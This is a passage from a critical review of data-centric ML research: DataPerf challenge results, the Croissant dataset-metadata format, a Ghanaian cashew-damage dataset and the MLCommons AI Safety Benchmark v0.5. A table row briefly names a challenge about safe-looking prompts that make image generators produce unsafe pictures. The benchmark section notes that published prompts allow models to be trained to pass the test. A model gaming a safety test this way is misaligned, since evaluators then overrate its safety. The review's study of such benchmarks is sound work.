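| Speech selection | Up to 25 or 60 training clips in each of three languages | F1 of 42.23 | F1 of 46.76 |
| Image selection | Training images for "cupcake", "hawk" and "sushi" | No separate baseline | F1 of 81.00 |
| Data cleaning | An order in which to check training images | 15.54% checked | 11.58% checked |
| Data acquisition | A plan for spending a budget among data sellers | Winner was 7.92% better | 76.45% accuracy |
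| Adversarial Nibbler | Safe-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures | None | Still open when MLCommons announced the winners |

Entrants in the cleaning challenge received a set of training images, some with wrong labels, and a smaller set with correct labels. The organisers had created the errors by flipping some labels and replacing others with a machine's predictions. According to DataPerf's *Training Set Cleaning*, entrants ranked all the training images, and the organisers then corrected their labels one at a time in that order, retraining the model after each correction.

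The score is the share of images that must be checked before the model is at least 95% as accurate as one trained on clean data. If A(k) is the accuracy after checking the first k of n images, the score is k/n for the smallest k at which A(k) ≥ 0.95 × A(n). A lower score is better. In an invented example with 300 images, a model trained on clean data is 80% accurate, so the target is 76%. An entrant whose order reaches the target after 30 images scores 10%, and one who needs 150 scores 50%.

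Random order required checking 51.75% of the images, and the original order required 53.50%. The strongest baseline, DataScope, required 15.54%. It uses a fast approximation of Shapley values to estimate how much each image helps or harms the model. According to MLCommons, the winning team, from the company Akridata, required 11.58%, about a quarter less than DataScope. Most of the saving over random order therefore came from a method that already existed.

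Two of the other results are harder to interpret. In the image-selection challenge, the three "baselines" that Mazumder and colleagues report use the same methods as the three winning entries and have the same scores after rounding, so the winners have no independent baseline. In the data-acquisition challenge, a team from Columbia University won by submitting repeatedly until it found the best single seller. MLCommons allowed this but called it impractical, since a real buyer can't try every seller first. The co-winner, Feiyang Kang, later one of Oala's co-authors on data deals, scored 76.17% by matching the sellers' data to the test data.

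#### Whether the gains carry over

None of the scoring rules tests whether data chosen for one model also helps a different kind of model. Some of the benefit probably carries over, because wrong labels harm most models. But the most harmful errors differ between models, and Akridata's team studied the weaknesses of the fixed model when deciding what to correct. Akridata's code is not open source, so outsiders cannot rerun the method with another model. Mazumder and colleagues planned a "Closed Division" that would run each entrant's algorithm on hidden training data, but this would test the algorithm on new data, not with a new model.

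Gains can also disappear on new data when the model stays the same. *NeurIPS2024 Ariel Data Challenge* (Blanchard, Casino and Gierschendorf, 2025) describes an entry in a different competition, on the atmospheres of distant planets. The team raised its score in its own tests from 35% to 55% by extracting 158 features from the signals instead of 10 and transforming the target values. But the score fell from 38% to 33% on the hidden test data, which included stars of a kind absent from the training set. Later versions reached 50%.

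#### What happened to DataPerf

After the first round, MLCommons merged DataPerf with Dynabench in a new DMLR working group. On Dynabench, people look for examples that fool a strong model, and researchers use these examples to train and test the next model. A test built this way can get harder as models improve, though it may also over-represent the weaknesses of the model people were trying to fool.

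In July 2025 the page for MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* working group listed Lilith Bat-Leah, Max Bartolo and Praveen Paritosh as chairs. Their goals included three workshops a year, three new Dynabench tasks a year, and measuring the quality of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. They were still looking for a sustainable way to fund the research. When MLCommons announced the winners, it said it would soon announce challenges for 2024, but there is no known second round. In April 2026 MLCommons still described the first five benchmarks in DataPerf's code repository and invited proposals for more.

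### Croissant: a common description for datasets

Croissant is a format for metadata, or information about a dataset. Dataset authors leave the data unchanged and add a file that specifies where the data is and how to read it, so common machine learning tools can load it without custom code. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues divide the format into four layers in *Croissant* (2024) and illustrate them with PASS, a large collection of unlabelled images.

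| Layer | What it records | Example from PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset metadata | Name, description, licence and citation | The name "PASS" and a CC BY 4.0 licence |
| Resources | The files and where to find them | A table, an archive, and a rule selecting every JPEG image in the archive |
| Structure | How the files' contents form records | Each image joins a row of the table when its filename matches a code in that row |
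| Semantics | What the values mean | Two of the numbers in the row are a latitude and a longitude |

The file can also record which items are for training and which are for testing. It stores a digital fingerprint of each data file so that users can detect damaged or altered copies.

Oala is one of 18 core contributors to the paper and a co-author of the format's specification. He also co-wrote *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), which describes an extension with fields for details such as how people collected and labelled the data, who the annotators were, and whether the data contains personal information. Datasheets already cover these topics, but the extension records them in a form that software can search.

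#### The user study

Akhtar and colleagues asked nine volunteers to fill in 16 Croissant fields for ten well-known datasets. Three volunteers described each dataset, giving 30 sets of answers. In 25 of the 30, the volunteer judged that Croissant captured the important information, and volunteers rated the specification understandable about 90% of the time. In seven sets, the volunteer found some fields redundant or impossible to complete, usually because the original authors had not documented details such as the annotators' demographics.

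The volunteers all came from the community developing Croissant, so the study gives little evidence of how newcomers would manage. One person supplied six of the 30 ratings. Akhtar and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the wording of the answers, so two correct descriptions look inconsistent if they use different words. They did not test whether people with a Croissant file load data faster or make fewer mistakes.

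#### From option to requirement

By 2024, more than 400,000 datasets on Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML had descriptions in the Croissant format. These sites generate the files automatically, so the figure mostly reflects decisions by a few platforms rather than careful documentation by individual dataset authors.

NeurIPS encouraged Croissant files in its datasets track in 2024 and required them in 2025. The 2025 chairs, Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025), wrote in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that many authors had found the files burdensome at first but that the tools had since improved. The track received 1,995 submissions that year, and in a survey after acceptance 16% of authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting data and creating the Croissant file. NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ* allowed authors with unsupported file types to give only general information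 and a description of the files.

In May 2026 the new chairs extended the requirement to include responsible-AI fields (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). These cover limitations, biases, personal information, suitable uses, social impact, synthetic data and the data's origins. NeurIPS warns that it may reject a paper without review if the file is invalid or the data is inaccessible, and that it may also reject a paper for leaving out the responsible-AI answers.

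The requirement made Croissant standard at a leading venue, but it is not independent evidence that the format works, because Joaquin Vanschoren helped create Croissant and was one of the track's chairs in both years.

#### Complete metadata and good data

A dataset can have a complete Croissant file and still contain bad data. If an annotator labels a photograph of a lion "tiger", the file can still be valid because it records that the dataset has a column of labels, but not whether each label is correct. The wrong labels in ImageNet would also pass validation.

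*Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that Oala co-developed. It writes Croissant files on the user's own computer, for hospitals and others who cannot upload their data to a public site. In a test on 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025, it produced valid files for 24. Where its output and the dataset authors' own files described the same fields, they agreed on 97.9% of the data types. The program inspected the format and contents of the data files but did not check whether any label was true.

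Croissant files are still useful for catching broken datasets. When Al Attrach and colleagues deliberately removed a file, renamed another and changed a column's name, validation detected all three changes. They write that Croissant covers a dataset's structure but not how people collected the data or chose whom to include, so authors still need datasheets or data cards. The responsible-AI fields partly fill this gap, but a reviewer can't tell whether the answers are accurate just by checking that the fields are filled in.

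Much of the information needed to fill in Croissant fields may not be written down anywhere. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) looked for 30 of these fields in 602 papers about datasets and found 64% of them on average. Nearly every paper gave the dataset's name and creator, and over 90% discussed its limitations, but fewer than 25% reported when the data was collected. A language model extracted the answers, and people checked them for only 102 of the papers, where the average was higher, at about 72%. Oala was one of the volunteer annotators.

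Arda and colleagues also tested whether AI could fill in the fields from the papers. The best of 24 systems scored 0.71 out of 1. Some of the difficulty comes from the format. The annotators disagreed about whether a dataset's "publisher" was the site hosting it, the conference or the authors' institution, and the volunteers in the 2024 study had also confused "publisher" with "creator".

### The cashew study in Ghana

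*Localized Data Work as a Precondition for Data-Centric ML* (2023), a poster that Oala co-wrote for the Honolulu workshop, describes a project to help cashew farmers identify what is damaging their trees. Akogo, Samori and colleagues collected the data, trained a model and built a desktop application. Seven of the eight authors worked at KaraAgro AI in Accra, and Oala was the last author. Germany's development agency GIZ funded the dataset.

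The KaraAgro team flew a drone over cashew farms in Ghana's Bono region on two trips, in November 2022 and January 2023, and took 4,736 usable images in six days. Stephen Torkpor, an agricultural scientist at the University of Ghana, recommended three labels: insect damage, disease, and "abiotic" stress, which is caused by non-living factors such as drought or poor soil. He trained the team to draw boxes around the damage and advised on unclear cases. Team members then reviewed one another's work.

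The best model had a mean average precision of 0.648. Under this measure, a detection is correct if it has the right label and its box overlaps enough with the annotator's. The measure combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of the damage that the model finds, averaged over the three labels, so a score of 0.648 does not mean that 64.8% of the diagnoses were right. The score probably slightly overstates the model's performance, because the team picked the best of more than two dozen training runs.

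The model recognised insect damage well but often confused disease with abiotic stress. The two can look alike, and a single plant can have both. Abiotic damage was also much more common in the dataset. The team tried to compensate by adding altered copies of images from the other classes, but kept some of the imbalance because it matched conditions on the farms. The confusion matters to farmers because a treatment for disease will not help a tree that lacks water or nutrients.

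The project shows that a small local team, with expert help, could build and release a dataset, a model and a working application. It does not establish the title's claim that local data work is a precondition for a useful result. To test that, the authors would have needed to compare their model, on the same Ghanaian test images, with one trained on cashew images from elsewhere. They also do not report whether farmers made better decisions or lost less of their crop.

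The authors write in their datasheet that the dataset is not representative, because it comes from one region in a year when the trees bloomed unusually late. They suggest collecting more images with different devices and cite Oala's work on camera drift.

### Where the evidence meets

DataPerf and the Ghana study both suggest that the choice of training examples matters more than their number. In DataPerf's cleaning challenge, correcting a well-chosen eighth of the images was nearly as good as correcting all of them. In the Ghana study, three of the training runs used the same model and settings but different images, and scored 0.61 with the original images, 0.60 with some background images added and 0.56 with more. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference between 0.61 and 0.60 may be chance.

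DataPerf's cleaning challenge depends on a correct label for every image, which the organisers had before they added the errors. In Ghana, by contrast, the team labelling the images had trouble telling similar kinds of damage apart and sent unclear cases to Torkpor. DataPerf's results show how to save effort when checking a label reveals the correct answer, but they are of little help when the checkers are unsure. A Croissant file can record how annotators handled unclear cases, but it can't show which of them was right.

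None of these studies tests whether better documentation leads to better models. Researchers could test this with the cashew data by giving several teams the same images, with full documentation for some teams and minimal documentation for others, and comparing the models they build. Plant scientists could also test leaves and soil from some of the trees. Correcting those trees' labels and retraining the same model would show how much of the confusion comes from the labels and how much from the photographs.

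### The AI safety benchmark

Oala is also one of about 100 authors on *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which presents a safety benchmark for chatbots. The team wrote 43,090 English prompts by combining templates with sentence fragments, and checked whether models gave unsafe responses. The prompts represented typical, malicious and vulnerable adults talking to a general-purpose assistant. They covered seven of the 13 hazard categories the team defined.

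The authors tested more than a dozen models but withheld their names, because version 0.5 was a trial and "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems". They published all the prompts so that others could examine them. But developers could also train on the published prompts, and a model might then pass the test while remaining unsafe in other conversations. The authors considered keeping some prompts secret in later versions.

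MLCommons replaced the trial version with AILuminate, its version 1.0, in 2024. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the developers of version 0.5 had found problems that could give people a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them for AILuminate. Over the following months, they identified many more problems, some of which had no known remedy. Whether Oala worked on AILuminate is unconfirmed.
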